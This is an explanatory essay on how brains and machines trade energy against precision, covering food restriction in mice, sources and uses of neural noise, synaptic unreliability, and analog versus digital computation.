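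Neurons in the visual cortex of the underfed mice used 29% less ATP on excitatory synaptic currents. These currents account for about 57% of signalling energy in grey matter, so the saving is about a sixth of the total. The neurons fired as often as before despite the weaker currents, because their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike and a given current changed the voltage by 22% more.

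These adjustments also made the neurons more sensitive to random fluctuations, so a small input that would normally have had no effect sometimes produced a spike. As a result, neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle responded to a 32% wider range of angles. From the activity of the cortex, Padamsey and colleagues could tell apart scenes from different environments as well as in normally fed mice, but they were worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same environment.

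The mice then took a vision test in a water maze, where they had to choose between two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The underfed mice learned the task as well as the others, but made more mistakes when the patterns were similar. This result is weaker than the recordings from neurons, because the two groups differed clearly at only one of the three smallest angles between the patterns, the middle one of 7.5 degrees.

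Scarcity made these brains use less energy, but they did this by running roughly the same code less precisely, not by finding a better one. The underfed mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue produces, and ten days of added leptin restored their visual precision while they were still on restricted food, so a lack of fuel in the cortex was not the immediate cause of the loss. Cutting precision therefore looks like a regulated response that helps the animal survive, and the brain seems to maintain its normal precision only when energy is plentiful.

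The effect may not apply to all animals. The follow-up study *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports that the cortex responds differently in male and female mice. Padamsey and colleagues also mention a rat study in which a milder diet, which slowed weight gain without causing weight loss, made the visual cortex more adaptable.

Padamsey and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry fruit flies shut down the neural pathways they need for long-term memory. When researchers switched the pathways back on, the flies could form memories again but were less likely to survive.

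The evolutionary argument could still be right, because a few weeks of hunger can reduce an animal's precision even if millions of years of scarcity gave its ancestors a good code. But the evidence does show that the energy supply still limits performance at the margin, at least in mice.

### More capable, or only more like a brain

The network experiments mostly measured how closely the networks resembled brains. A network and a cortex may look alike because both conserve the same resources, and conserving them may not improve ability. A better test would train two networks of the same size on the same data, with an energy penalty on only one, and compare their performance on problems unlike those in training.

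The penalised network may do better because a network with plenty of capacity can memorise accidental details of its training examples, and a penalty on activity or connection strengths makes this harder. Engineers have long used such penalties for this purpose. The benefit tends to be greatest when there are few examples, and too strong a penalty makes a network miss real patterns too.

Even a clear success would be stronger evidence that using energy economically helps than that having little of it does. Ali and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary computers with plenty of power. The "energy" in their work was a term in a formula, and they could have given it any weight. If such a term improves learning, engineers can include it however much electricity they have.

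The recent history of AI also counts against the idea that capable systems need a tight energy budget. Models became far more capable as companies used more energy to train them, with an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes the electricity use of AI facilities as vast and growing. It argues that AI could become both more capable and more efficient by borrowing from neurobiology, for instance by connecting units sparsely. The claim about efficiency is easier to support. GPUs compute with dense grids of numbers, so their energy use grows with the square of the number of units, while a brain's energy use grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons.

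AI companies also have reasons to look for more efficient methods, because their money and chips are limited. When they find one, they can use the savings to train a larger model, so both ability and energy use go up. Rising energy use therefore doesn't show that efficiency is useless. Scarcity may speed up the search for good methods, but a system that has them will usually do better with more energy.

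Something similar may have happened in human evolution. Flies, mice and people all descend from animals that had to economise on energy, so scarcity alone can't explain why people reason better than flies. Our ancestors' brains came to use much more energy in total, even though a gram of human cortex uses less than a gram of rat cortex. If energy-efficient coding helped to make people intelligent, it did so while the brain's energy supply was increasing.

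## Noise in neurons and whether it is a cost or a tool

Hunger made the neurons in Padamsey and colleagues' mice more sensitive to random fluctuations, but well-fed brains are noisy too. When an animal sees the same picture twice, a neuron in its cortex usually fires a different number of spikes each time, and at different moments. Some neuroscientists see this variability as a defect that brains have to average away, while others think brains use it.

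Noise is variation in a signal that carries no information about what the signal represents. Variation can look like noise when nobody has measured its cause. For example, a neuron may respond differently the second time an animal sees the same picture because the animal has moved its eyes or become drowsy, and an observer who knew this could have predicted the change.

Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, reduced this uncertainty by tracking mice's whiskers while recording from neurons that respond to touch. Without the tracking, the effects of the mouse's own movements would have looked like noise. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods, on the scale of milliseconds, after a whisker touched something. In a Poisson process, the usual standard for random firing, spikes arrive by chance at some average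 rate and the variance of the count equals its mean. The touch responses varied less than that, and often as little as possible. The minimum variance isn't zero, because a neuron can't fire half a spike. A neuron that averages half a spike per touch must fire on some touches and not on others, so its variance is at least 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a Poisson process.

Neurons can also produce random-looking spikes without having random parts. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spikes look like those of a Poisson process. This was true even when the network sustained its own activity with no external noise.

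### Where the noise comes from

Some of the variation is random at its source, because heat makes the ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and close unpredictably. The number open at a given moment therefore varies, which can shift the time of a spike or occasionally cause or prevent one.

Synapses add much more noise. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the chance that a spike releases any transmitter at between 0.2 and 0.8 for synapses in the brain, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. If ten spikes reach a cell at about the same time, typically two to eight will have an effect, but the number could be anything from none to ten. The effect of each successful release also varies, because packets hold different amounts of transmitter and the receiving channels respond partly by chance.

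The third source is the activity of the rest of the brain. A cortical neuron receives thousands of spikes a second, which keep its voltage fluctuating. Most of these spikes have nothing to do with the stimulus an experimenter is studying. Whether they count as noise depends on the question, because they may carry information about something else even though they make it harder to infer the stimulus from this neuron's activity.

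### Precise neurons in an unpredictable network

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Mainen and Sejnowski tested how much noise the spike mechanism itself adds. They kept slices of rat cortex alive, blocked the synapses with drugs, and repeatedly injected the same current into a neuron. When the current was constant, the first spike came at nearly the same time on every trial, with a spread of 0.6 milliseconds. But small differences in the gaps between spikes added up, and by the end of the 0.9-second pulse the spread had grown to 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated as it would with many synapses active, almost every spike fell within a millisecond of its time on the other trials.

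Noise shifts the timing of a spike more when the voltage is rising slowly as it reaches the threshold. If random fluctuations shift the voltage by 0.2 millivolts while it is rising by only 0.05 millivolts per millisecond, the spike comes 4 milliseconds early or late. If the voltage is rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond, the error is 0.2 milliseconds. A sudden burst of input brings the voltage to the threshold faster than a constant current does, so the spike's timing is more precise.

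London, Roth and colleagues (2010) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They recorded from neurons in living rats, in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Those spikes disturb other neurons in turn. The team calculated that this spreading disturbance makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts whatever the stimulus, and called this variation pure noise. This is 15% to 30% of the 15 millivolts between a neuron's resting voltage and its firing threshold.

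*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* reports an extreme case of the same effect. In its simulation of 3.5 million neurons, adding a single spike changed the firing in every area of the simulated cortex within 50 milliseconds.

Mainen and Sejnowski repeated exactly the same input, which never happens in a living brain, and found that turning voltage into spikes adds little noise. London and colleagues instead tested what happens when the input differs by one spike. A neuron that responds precisely to its input also responds precisely to small disturbances in it, so a network of precise neurons can easily be unpredictable. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) had already found that neurons fire much more variably in a living brain than in a slice of brain tissue, and that the spike mechanism does not seem to be the cause.

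London and colleagues argued that a brain this noisy must either use very large, fast jumps in voltage, which they rarely saw, or rely mainly on a rate code. In a rate code, neurons convey information through their average number of spikes, and the exact timing of the spikes does not matter.

"Pure noise" may be too strong a description. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice while recording from 100 to 300 neighbouring neurons. About 15% of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds. From their activity, a program could identify which of up to ten neurons the light had triggered, with about 60% accuracy. The disturbance therefore held information about where it started, although this information faded soon after the light went off. The comparison with the earlier study is limited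 because the light typically added one to seven spikes, and because the program was trained on more than a hundred repetitions for each neuron, which a brain dealing with a new event would not have.

The same sensitivity also helps neurons respond quickly. Malyshev (2013) found that the combined firing rate of neurons in slices of rat visual cortex changes within 2 to 2.5 milliseconds of a tiny extra input. A network that ignored small disturbances would be less noisy, but it would also react more slowly to small signals that mattered.

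### What reliability costs

A brain can reduce noise by using more of whatever carries the signal. Suppose a signal travels on N carriers, such as ions, packets of transmitter or spikes, and each gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The number that get through averages Np, and its variance is Np(1 − p). The signal-to-noise ratio is the average divided by the typical variation, which is the square root of the variance:

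Np ÷ √(Np(1 − p)) = √N × √(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The ratio therefore grows as the square root of N. When p is one half, it equals √N exactly.

| Carriers | Average number that get through | Typical variation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 160 | 80 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 640 | 320 | 12.6 | 25.3 |

The number of levels that a receiver can tell apart is proportional to this ratio. One more bit of precision means twice as many levels, which takes four times as many carriers. Each row of the table uses four times the carriers of the row above and gains one bit. (A digital machine gains a bit by adding one more switch, so high precision costs it much less.)

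Rate codes also need more neurons or more time to overcome noise. In a tenth of a second, a neuron firing at random 50 times a second produces 5 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. At 55 times a second, it would average 5.5. Averaging over 20 such neurons reduces the standard deviation to half a spike, which is the same size as the difference between the two rates. Making that difference twice as large relative to the noise takes 80 neurons, or the same 20 neurons for four times as long.

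The law also assumes that the carriers vary independently. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward stochastic neural computing*, point out that neurons drawing on a common pool of inputs inevitably end up with correlated fluctuations, and averaging can't remove noise that they share. If each pair of neurons has a correlation of r, the variance of the average of N of them is

σ² × (1/N + r(1 − 1/N)),

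where σ² is the variance of one neuron. With r at only 0.01, 10,000 neurons do about as well as 99 independent ones. A brain can't buy unlimited precision simply by adding neurons that listen to the same sources.

Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, estimated the energy needed to make a single synapse more reliable without changing the average size of its signal. They considered four things the synapse might need more of and worked out how the energy for each rises as the noise falls. Each factor in the table applies only to the energy for one of these things, not to the synapse's total energy use.

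| What the synapse needs more of | Energy for it when the noise halves |
|---|---|
| Calcium to trigger release, which pumps must then remove | 1.4 times as much |
| Membrane, to wrap the transmitter in many small packets | 1.6 times as much |
| Actin, the protein scaffold that holds the packets | 2.5 times as much |
| Movement of packets to the place of release | 4 times as much |

The last row again follows the square-root law, since halving the noise takes four times as many packets. Nobody knows how the four results combine in a real synapse, so their direction is more useful than their size.

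### Why synapses fail so often

A synapse that fails half the time may not be wasteful, even though the sending neuron has already used energy to make the spike. By the square-root law, losing half the signal carriers lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2, which loses half a bit. A group of synapses that carried a signal with 5 bits of precision would still carry 4.5 bits, and the receiving cell would use half as much energy to pump ions back out. That pumping accounts for the largest share of the energy the brain uses for signalling.

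In 2002 Levy and Baxter applied an argument of this type to a whole neuron. Rusakov and colleagues explain that a neuron receives about a thousand inputs but has only one output, so it must discard nearly all the information it receives. Random failures at the synapses remove some information that would have been lost anyway. For realistic output rates, the information per release of transmitter is greatest when synapses succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, which is the range found in brains. Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk (2013), in *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems*, simulated Levy and Baxter's model neuron and found that synaptic noise could as much as double its efficiency, especially when the neuron fired easily.

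Harris, Jolivet and Attwell supported the same explanation in 2012. An experiment on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, provides some direct evidence for it. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports that only about one in five spikes arriving at this synapse makes the receiving neuron fire. Electronically strengthening the synapse's effect let it pass on up to four times as much information, but the information per unit of energy was highest near the synapse's natural strength. The experiment varied the size of the signal and not the failure rate, so it supports the general principle more than the particular claim about failures.

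The answer also depends on which energy use is included. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* describes a study by Lu and colleagues that found reliable synapses more efficient. That study included only the energy that the sending side uses. The receiving side uses much more, so the case for unreliable synapses looks stronger when that energy is included.

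One kind of synaptic noise, variation in the size of successful signals, saves no transmitter. Rusakov and colleagues calculate that it would not raise the information per release if the neuron's threshold were set perfectly. Yet one study they cite suggests that the structure of common excitatory synapses makes this variation as large as possible. They think current theory may be missing a use for it.

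On this account, synaptic failure helps a brain that is short of energy, but a machine with plenty of power and signals that use little energy would have no reason to copy it. Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, found another possible benefit. In networks whose synapses could fail and learn how often to fail, most of the energy went to a small set of important synapses. Protecting those synapses from change helped the network learn new things without losing old ones.

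### How precisely a synapse stores its strength

A synapse can be unreliable from one spike to the next and still have a precisely set strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated this precision from electron-microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that forms new memories. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had received the same spikes and sat on the same cell, so their strengths should match if experience sets strength precisely.

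They did match, in 17 pairs from three animals. The bulbs on the dendrite that hold the synapses, whose size closely tracks the strength of the connection, typically differed by about 8%. Across the whole sample, the largest was 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, each about 17% larger than the one before, and

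log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. The sample is small, and the calculation uses size as a stand-in for strength, but the 4.7-bit estimate is meant as a minimum.

Bartol and colleagues then asked how a synapse that often fails could have its strength set so exactly. Averaging over many spikes would do it. With a release probability of p, reaching a relative variation of 0.083 takes

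n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

spikes, which is 145 when p is 0.5 and 1,306 when p is 0.1. At one spike a second, those take about 2.4 minutes and 22 minutes. The 4.7 bits therefore describe what a synapse can store after minutes of activity. A single spike arriving at it conveys much less, since it may do nothing at all.

### Weak signals and stochastic resonance

Stochastic resonance is the clearest example for the claim that noise can be useful in itself, and not only a result of saving energy. A weak input may never bring a neuron to its threshold on its own, but adding some noise pushes the neuron over the threshold some of the time.

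Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives a signal that is present half the time, contributing 0.8 when present and 0 when absent. The noise follows a bell curve with the spread shown in the table. Information is the average amount an observer learns about the signal from seeing whether the neuron fired, and it can be at most 1 bit.

| Threshold | Noise | Fires when signal is present | Fires when signal is absent | Information (bits) |
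|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 16% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 42% | 16% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 46% | 31% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 84% | 16% | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

With the threshold at 1, a moderate amount of noise works best. More noise than that makes the neuron fire nearly as often without the signal as with it. But the last two rows are better than all the others, because lowering the threshold helps more than adding noise. Once the threshold is right, noise only makes the results worse. Rusakov and colleagues found the same thing in a detailed simulation of a hippocampal neuron with 50 synapses. Some extra noise made it fire more reliably in response to a weak input, but making the cell more excitable worked better.

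They offer two reasons why a brain might need noise anyway. Learning keeps changing the strength of synapses and the excitability of cells, so thresholds may never stay at their best setting for long. Noise also makes a neuron's response more gradual. Imagine 1,000 identical neurons with a threshold of 1. Without noise, none of them fires when the input is 0.8 or 0.9, and all of them fire when it is 1.1. With independent Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 309, 401 and 599 fire, so the number that fire tracks the strength of the input. Without noise, changing the threshold the neurons share can't produce this graded response, but giving them different thresholds could. Brains have many kinds of neurons, so noise is an easy way to get a graded response but not the only one.

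### Noise as a way of representing uncertainty

Animals often have to act on incomplete evidence, and it helps them to know how uncertain they are. According to the sampling hypothesis, activity in the cortex at any moment represents one possible state of the world, and its variation over time represents the animal's uncertainty. If a dim shape is 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a dog, the activity would spend 70% of its time in a "cat" pattern and 30% in a "dog" pattern. Lars Buesing and colleagues worked out in 2011 how networks of spiking neurons could do this, and Gergő Orbán and colleagues argued in 2016 that sampling accounts for features of the variability in visual cortex.

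Sampling is attractive because exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. A scene with 30 features, each of which may be present or absent, has over a billion possible combinations. A network that samples doesn't have to list them all, because it visits the plausible ones often and the others hardly ever. But samples take time, and the square-root law applies to them too. After 10 independent samples, the estimate of 70% would typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and after 100 by about 5. If each new sample took 20 milliseconds, 100 of them would take two seconds, which is too slow to dodge a car. Several groups of neurons could sample at once, but that requires more cells.

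In *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015), Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues showed that unreliable synapses could supply the randomness for sampling. Each connection in their simulated network passed on a spike only with some probability. In a test with ten units, the network sampled about as accurately as a standard algorithm did after 100,000 steps. A larger version learned to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 4.4%. These results make sampling by synapse plausible, but recognising digits is an easy task by current standards, and the network's success is little evidence that a cortex works the same way.

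Qi and colleagues describe several alternatives to sampling. In one, the pattern of firing rates across a group of neurons represents all the probabilities at once, with no need to wait for samples. In another, the network is deterministic, and uncertain sensory information causes its irregular activity. They also note that researchers have trained ordinary artificial networks, with no noise in their units, to do tasks that involve probabilities. A system can therefore reason about uncertainty without behaving randomly.

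Malkin and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, giving each connection its own level of noise and penalising the network for making connections reliable, since reliability uses energy. Noise made the network less accurate. But it did much better when noise could differ between connections than when all of them were equally noisy, because it used its energy on the connections that mattered most.

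Connections that received more input were then less noisy, and noisier connections learned faster. Researchers had already found both patterns in the visual cortex of animals, and had predicted them from the theory of Bayesian synapses, which says that a synapse tracks how uncertain its own best strength is. Under this theory, a connection with little evidence behind it should change a lot when new evidence arrives. Malkin and colleagues proved that minimising their combined cost also improves a guarantee on how well the network approximates Bayesian inference, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, so the network's resemblance to Bayesian synapses isn't a coincidence.

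They give two interpretations. Evolution may have arrived at Bayesian inference by saving energy, or synapses may look Bayesian only because they save energy, without the brain using their noise to represent anything. Deciding between these would take evidence that other parts of the brain respond to the uncertainty that the noise reflects. Without it, the patterns in synapses fit noise as a cost and noise as a tool equally well. Newer work has built on the energy argument, and *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* reports that the relation between energy and reliability has held up in five datasets.

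### Learning by random trial

Random variation can also help a system find better behaviour. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) argue in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* that brains may use their own noise in this way. In the simplest version, every connection strength shifts by a small random amount, and a signal indicates whether the result was better or worse. If it was better, the connections keep some of the change. If it was worse, they move the opposite way.

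This works because the random shifts are unrelated to each other. Let gᵢ be the effect that connection i has on the error, and let each connection shift by a small step s times a random number ξᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1. The error then changes by about

s × (g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + gₙξₙ).

Dividing this by s and multiplying it by ξᵢ gives an estimate for connection i. Over many trials, the terms from all the other connections average to zero, leaving gᵢ. The estimate for each connection requires only its own random shift and one signal shared by the whole network, and the brain has chemical signals that spread widely enough to serve as that shared signal.

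The weakness of this method is that it needs averaging over many trials. In any one trial, the terms from the other n − 1 connections together are about √n times as large as the one that matters, if the effects are of similar size. A clear estimate therefore takes roughly n trials, or about a million for a network with a million connections. Artificial networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates the effect of every connection in one backward pass. García Fernández and colleagues accept that methods based on random trials usually learn more slowly, though they say recent versions approach the performance of backpropagation. They also consider it very unlikely that brains can do backpropagation. If so, learning from noise may be the best a brain can do, and a machine that can calculate these effects directly gains less from it.

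There is more direct evidence for randomness in behaviour, and *Intelligence plays dice* (Sabuncu, 2020) collects examples. Monkeys make highly random choices when they compete with others, which makes sense because a predictable player is easy to beat. When something threatens a group of pea aphids, some jump off the plant and others go on feeding, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the whole group's meal. In fruit flies, silencing certain neurons changed how much the flies' movements varied without changing the average movement. This last result is the most informative because it suggests that a brain can control how variable it is, rather than varying only because its parts are noisy.

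### Protection against overfitting

Overfitting occurs when a network memorises accidental details of its training examples. A common remedy, besides penalties on activity or connection strengths, is dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step of training. Because any unit's partners may be switched off, the network has to spread what it learns across many units. The effect resembles training many smaller networks and averaging their answers. Sabuncu lists dropout among the most successful uses of randomness in machine learning, along with randomly altering the training images and training on random batches of data.

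Random synapse failure has a similar effect on a brain, and Neftci and colleagues argue that the failing connections in their network provided this benefit as well as producing samples. After they removed the weakest 80% of the connections and briefly retrained the network, its error rate stayed below 5%.

Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, made the most direct comparison by training spiking networks of the same design with and without noise in their neurons' voltages. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one noisy network scored 93.9%, and the same network without noise scored 91.9%. The noisy networks also stayed much more accurate when the researchers disturbed their spikes at random. On another set of images, their lead in accuracy grew from 4.5% under a small disturbance to 46.3% under one four times as large.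 The second result is less surprising than the first, because a network trained with noise should cope well with more of it.

Engineers usually turn dropout off when training ends, so that the finished network uses all its units and gives the same answer each time. An animal's synapses go on failing while it hunts or runs away, which weakens the parallel between dropout and synaptic failure. If the benefit of noise is better learning, the brain still has to cope with its disadvantages afterwards, although an animal never completely stops learning.

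### Random numbers on demand

Most of these benefits appeared in simulations on digital computers, which have almost no noise. The programs used pseudorandom number generators, short calculations that follow fixed rules but produce output that passes for random. Such a generator lets an engineer choose where the noise goes, how much there is and when it stops. As Sabuncu notes, it can also repeat a sequence exactly, which makes a faulty program much easier to correct. Chatbots already use random numbers in this way to pick each word from a list of likely ones.

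Experiments by Neftci and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues show that noise can help a network, but also that reliable hardware can provide that noise. This is a serious objection to treating the brain's noise as an advantage. An unreliable component adds noise everywhere, including to the parts of a calculation that need to be exact. An engineer who wants physical randomness can also put a small noisy circuit on an otherwise reliable chip, as makers of ordinary processors already do for encryption.

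The best reply, from Neftci and colleagues, is that a spiking network with a separate source of noise uses energy on the extra neurons and wiring needed to deliver it. A synapse that fails on its own supplies the randomness where the network uses it. Some engineers hope to do the same with electronic devices that are naturally erratic.

How much energy this would save depends on what the noise is for. A simple generator makes 32 random bits with six elementary operations, each of which should take no more energy than a 32-bit addition, or about 20 femtojoules. The total is at most 120 femtojoules, about half the energy of one MAC in the circuit that Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated. A connection that works half the time needs one random bit per use, which adds under 2% to the energy of its MAC. Choosing a probability to 8-bit precision adds about 12%, and bell-curve noise with a fresh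 value for every connection adds more. These figures leave out the energy for moving the bits around, which could be larger. Dropout uses much less energy for randomness because one random choice covers a whole unit and its thousands of connections. Noise that takes no energy to generate therefore saves a meaningful amount in a machine that needs independent noise at every synapse, but a trivial amount in most present uses.

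Two 2026 reviews by Feng and Du make a much bolder case for noise. In *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, they argue that the brain owes its abilities to its noise, irregular parts and chaotic activity. In *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*, they go further, proposing that a brain's intelligence is proportional to its diversity and that digital circuits lose creativity and the ability to explore because they remove noise. Since the reviews share authors and a thesis, they count as one opinion.

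To support a claim of proportionality, an experiment would have to vary the amount of noise or variety in a system and measure how its abilities change. In the closest experiments, Ma and colleagues found that noise raised accuracy by two percentage points, while Malkin and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, so the effect seems to depend on how much noise there is and where. Feng and Du also argue that a continuous system has vastly more possible states than a digital one. That is true mathematically, but noise limits how many of those states a receiver can tell apart. The number was about 26 for the synapses that Bartol and colleagues measured.

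Feng and Du propose that brains learn by combining random changes in the connections with a broadcast signal of success, much like the method García Fernández and colleagues describe. They present their proposal as a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks. A digital computer can run the method too, using random numbers in place of the noise.

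## Analog and digital computing, and what each gives up

Noise does more damage when one step of a calculation passes it on to the next. Whether that happens depends on how a machine represents numbers.

In an analog system, a continuous physical quantity, such as a voltage or a number of molecules, represents a number, and any change in the quantity changes the number. In a digital system, the designer divides the quantity's range into bands, usually two, and every value in a band counts as the same symbol. Each stage of a digital circuit restores its output to the standard level for its band before passing it on.

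Suppose a signal between 0 and 100 millivolts passes through 100 stages, and each stage adds random noise of about 10 millivolts. In an analog chain, the errors build up to about √100 × 10 = 100 millivolts, as large as the signal's full range. Each stage of a digital chain instead resets anything below 50 millivolts to 0 and anything above to 100, which represents 1. Noise flips the bit only if it reaches five times its typical size, which happens about once in 3.5 million stages. The chance of a wrong bit at the end is therefore about 3 in 100,000. But a digital wire carries only one bit, while a single analog stage with this much noise could convey about ten levels.

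A neuron uses both analog and digital signals. The voltage changes that add up in its dendrites are analog. They fade as they spread, and in a thin fibre they fall to about a third of their size within roughly a millimetre. Spikes can travel a metre without fading because ion channels along the axon regenerate them to full height. The next synapse turns each spike back into a graded voltage. Many cells in the retina send signals less than a millimetre and never spike, which suggests that spikes are largely a way of sending signals over longer distances.

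Spikes are digital in height but, unlike a computer's bits, analog in timing. A digital chip rounds time off to the ticks of its clock, but a neuron can fire at any moment, so the gap between two spikes is a continuous quantity that noise can alter.

### Why the cheaper method depends on precision

In an analog circuit, the physics of the parts does the arithmetic. When two wires meet, their currents add. When a voltage drives a current through a resistor, the current equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance (how easily it lets current pass). A digital circuit needs many switches to do the same operations. But each extra bit of analog precision takes about four times as many signal carriers, because of the square-root law. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) reviews these trade-offs in electronics and in the nervous system.

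Sarpeshkar later applied the analysis to living cells, whose parts can be counted. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) compares two ways for a yeast cell to add two numbers.

The analog method needs two genes that make the same protein. Each input controls one gene, and the total amount of protein is the sum. For 8 bits of precision, the random variation has to be so small that the cell needs about 4⁸ = 65,536 molecules. Noise in the inputs adds to noise in the output, which quadruples the total number needed, and noise from messenger RNA raises it to roughly a million.

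The digital method represents each bit by a protein that is either plentiful (20,000 molecules) or scarce (100). Adding two N-bit numbers takes 17N − 7 such proteins, counting the inputs and the output of every logic gate. At 8 bits that is 129 proteins, and if half of them are plentiful at any time, the total is about 1.3 million molecules. The table extends both calculations to other precisions.

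| Precision | Analog adder, molecules | Digital adder, molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | about 4,000 | about 610,000 |
| 6 bits | about 60,000 | about 950,000 |
| 8 bits | about 1 million | about 1.3 million |
| 10 bits | about 16 million | about 1.6 million |

The analog adder needs 1/150 as many proteins as the digital adder at 4 bits of precision, but ten times as many at 10 bits. Every two extra bits multiply the analog adder's protein count by 16, while adding only 34 proteins to the digital adder.

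The crossover between analog and digital depends on the assumptions. Sarpeshkar found it near 10 bits when he measured power instead of molecules. At that precision, a single addition would use almost a yeast cell's whole energy supply. The crossover would fall to about 7 bits if 2,000 molecules were enough to signal a 1. He expected every computation to have a crossover, at a higher precision for tasks that need few analog parts.

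Electronic circuits show a similar pattern. The energy of a digital multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, according to the model in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026). Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies it by four, while the energy of an analog circuit limited by noise rises 256-fold. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, found that analog circuits can use less energy than digital ones below typically 8 bits. At very low precision, noise no longer sets the energy of an analog circuit, so that energy falls less steeply as precision drops.

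A trained neural network can run on 4-bit numbers or even coarser ones, well within the range where analog arithmetic uses little energy. But Murmann noted that training tends to need at least 8 bits, in a floating-point format. An analog machine is therefore better suited to running a trained network than to training one by the standard method.

### The cost of converting between the two

A machine that multiplies in analog form and does everything else digitally has to convert signals in both directions. In the usual design, each weight is the conductance of a small device at a crossing point in a grid of wires. One candidate device is the memristor, whose resistance can be set by passing current through it. The inputs arrive as voltages along the rows, and the currents in each column add up to a weighted sum of the inputs. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026)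 points out that the weights in such a grid never move, so converters replace data movement as the largest use of energy.

A sum needs more precision than its parts. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives the example of a column of 256 devices, each with 5 bits, or 32 levels. The column's current can take 32 × 256 = 8,192 values, so a converter needs 13 bits to distinguish them all. Where noise limits precision, each extra bit quadruples the converter's power, so 13 bits would take 4⁸, or about 65,000 times, as much power as 5. Designers instead use coarser converters and discard the finest detail, or share one converter among many columns and wait longer for the results. Even so, the converters usually use more resources than any other part of such a design, according to *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024).

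One solution is to discard almost all of the sum's detail. The design in *LIMO* (2025) reduces each column's total to a single bit, in effect whether it is above or below a threshold, and relies on training to compensate for the loss. Similarly, a neuron doesn't need to transmit the exact total of its inputs, only to reach its threshold at about the right time.

### A mixture over many wires

Sarpeshkar concluded in 1998 that the most efficient computer combines analog and digital computing. It spreads information over many wires, each with the moderate signal-to-noise ratio that is most efficient.

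A simple calculation shows why a best value exists. Suppose a machine has to send 8 bits and can split them over n wires. A wire that carries b bits uses 4ᵇ units of energy for its signal, plus a fixed amount for being there at all, which covers its leakage and the circuits at its ends. The table sets the fixed amount at 100 units. (The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the 1998 paper.)

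| Wires | Bits on each | Signal energy | Fixed energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 65,536 | 100 | 65,636 |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 200 | 712 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 400 | 464 |
| 8 | 1 | 32 | 800 | 832 |

Four wires carrying 2 bits each use the least energy to send 8 bits. A single wire precise enough to carry all 8 bits uses far too much energy, and eight wires carrying 1 bit each waste energy on overhead. If the fixed overhead per wire were 1,000 units, two wires would be best, and if it were 1 unit, the fully digital arrangement of eight wires would be best. A brain and a chip have different overheads, so the best mixture of analog and digital for one may be wrong for the other.

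The same approach can get high precision from imprecise parts. Sarpeshkar described an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers using four analog units, each precise to only 4 bits. He thought cells probably compute with many interacting parts, each with 2 to 5 bits of precision. Bartol and colleagues' figure of 4.7 bits for the stored strength of a synapse is within that range.

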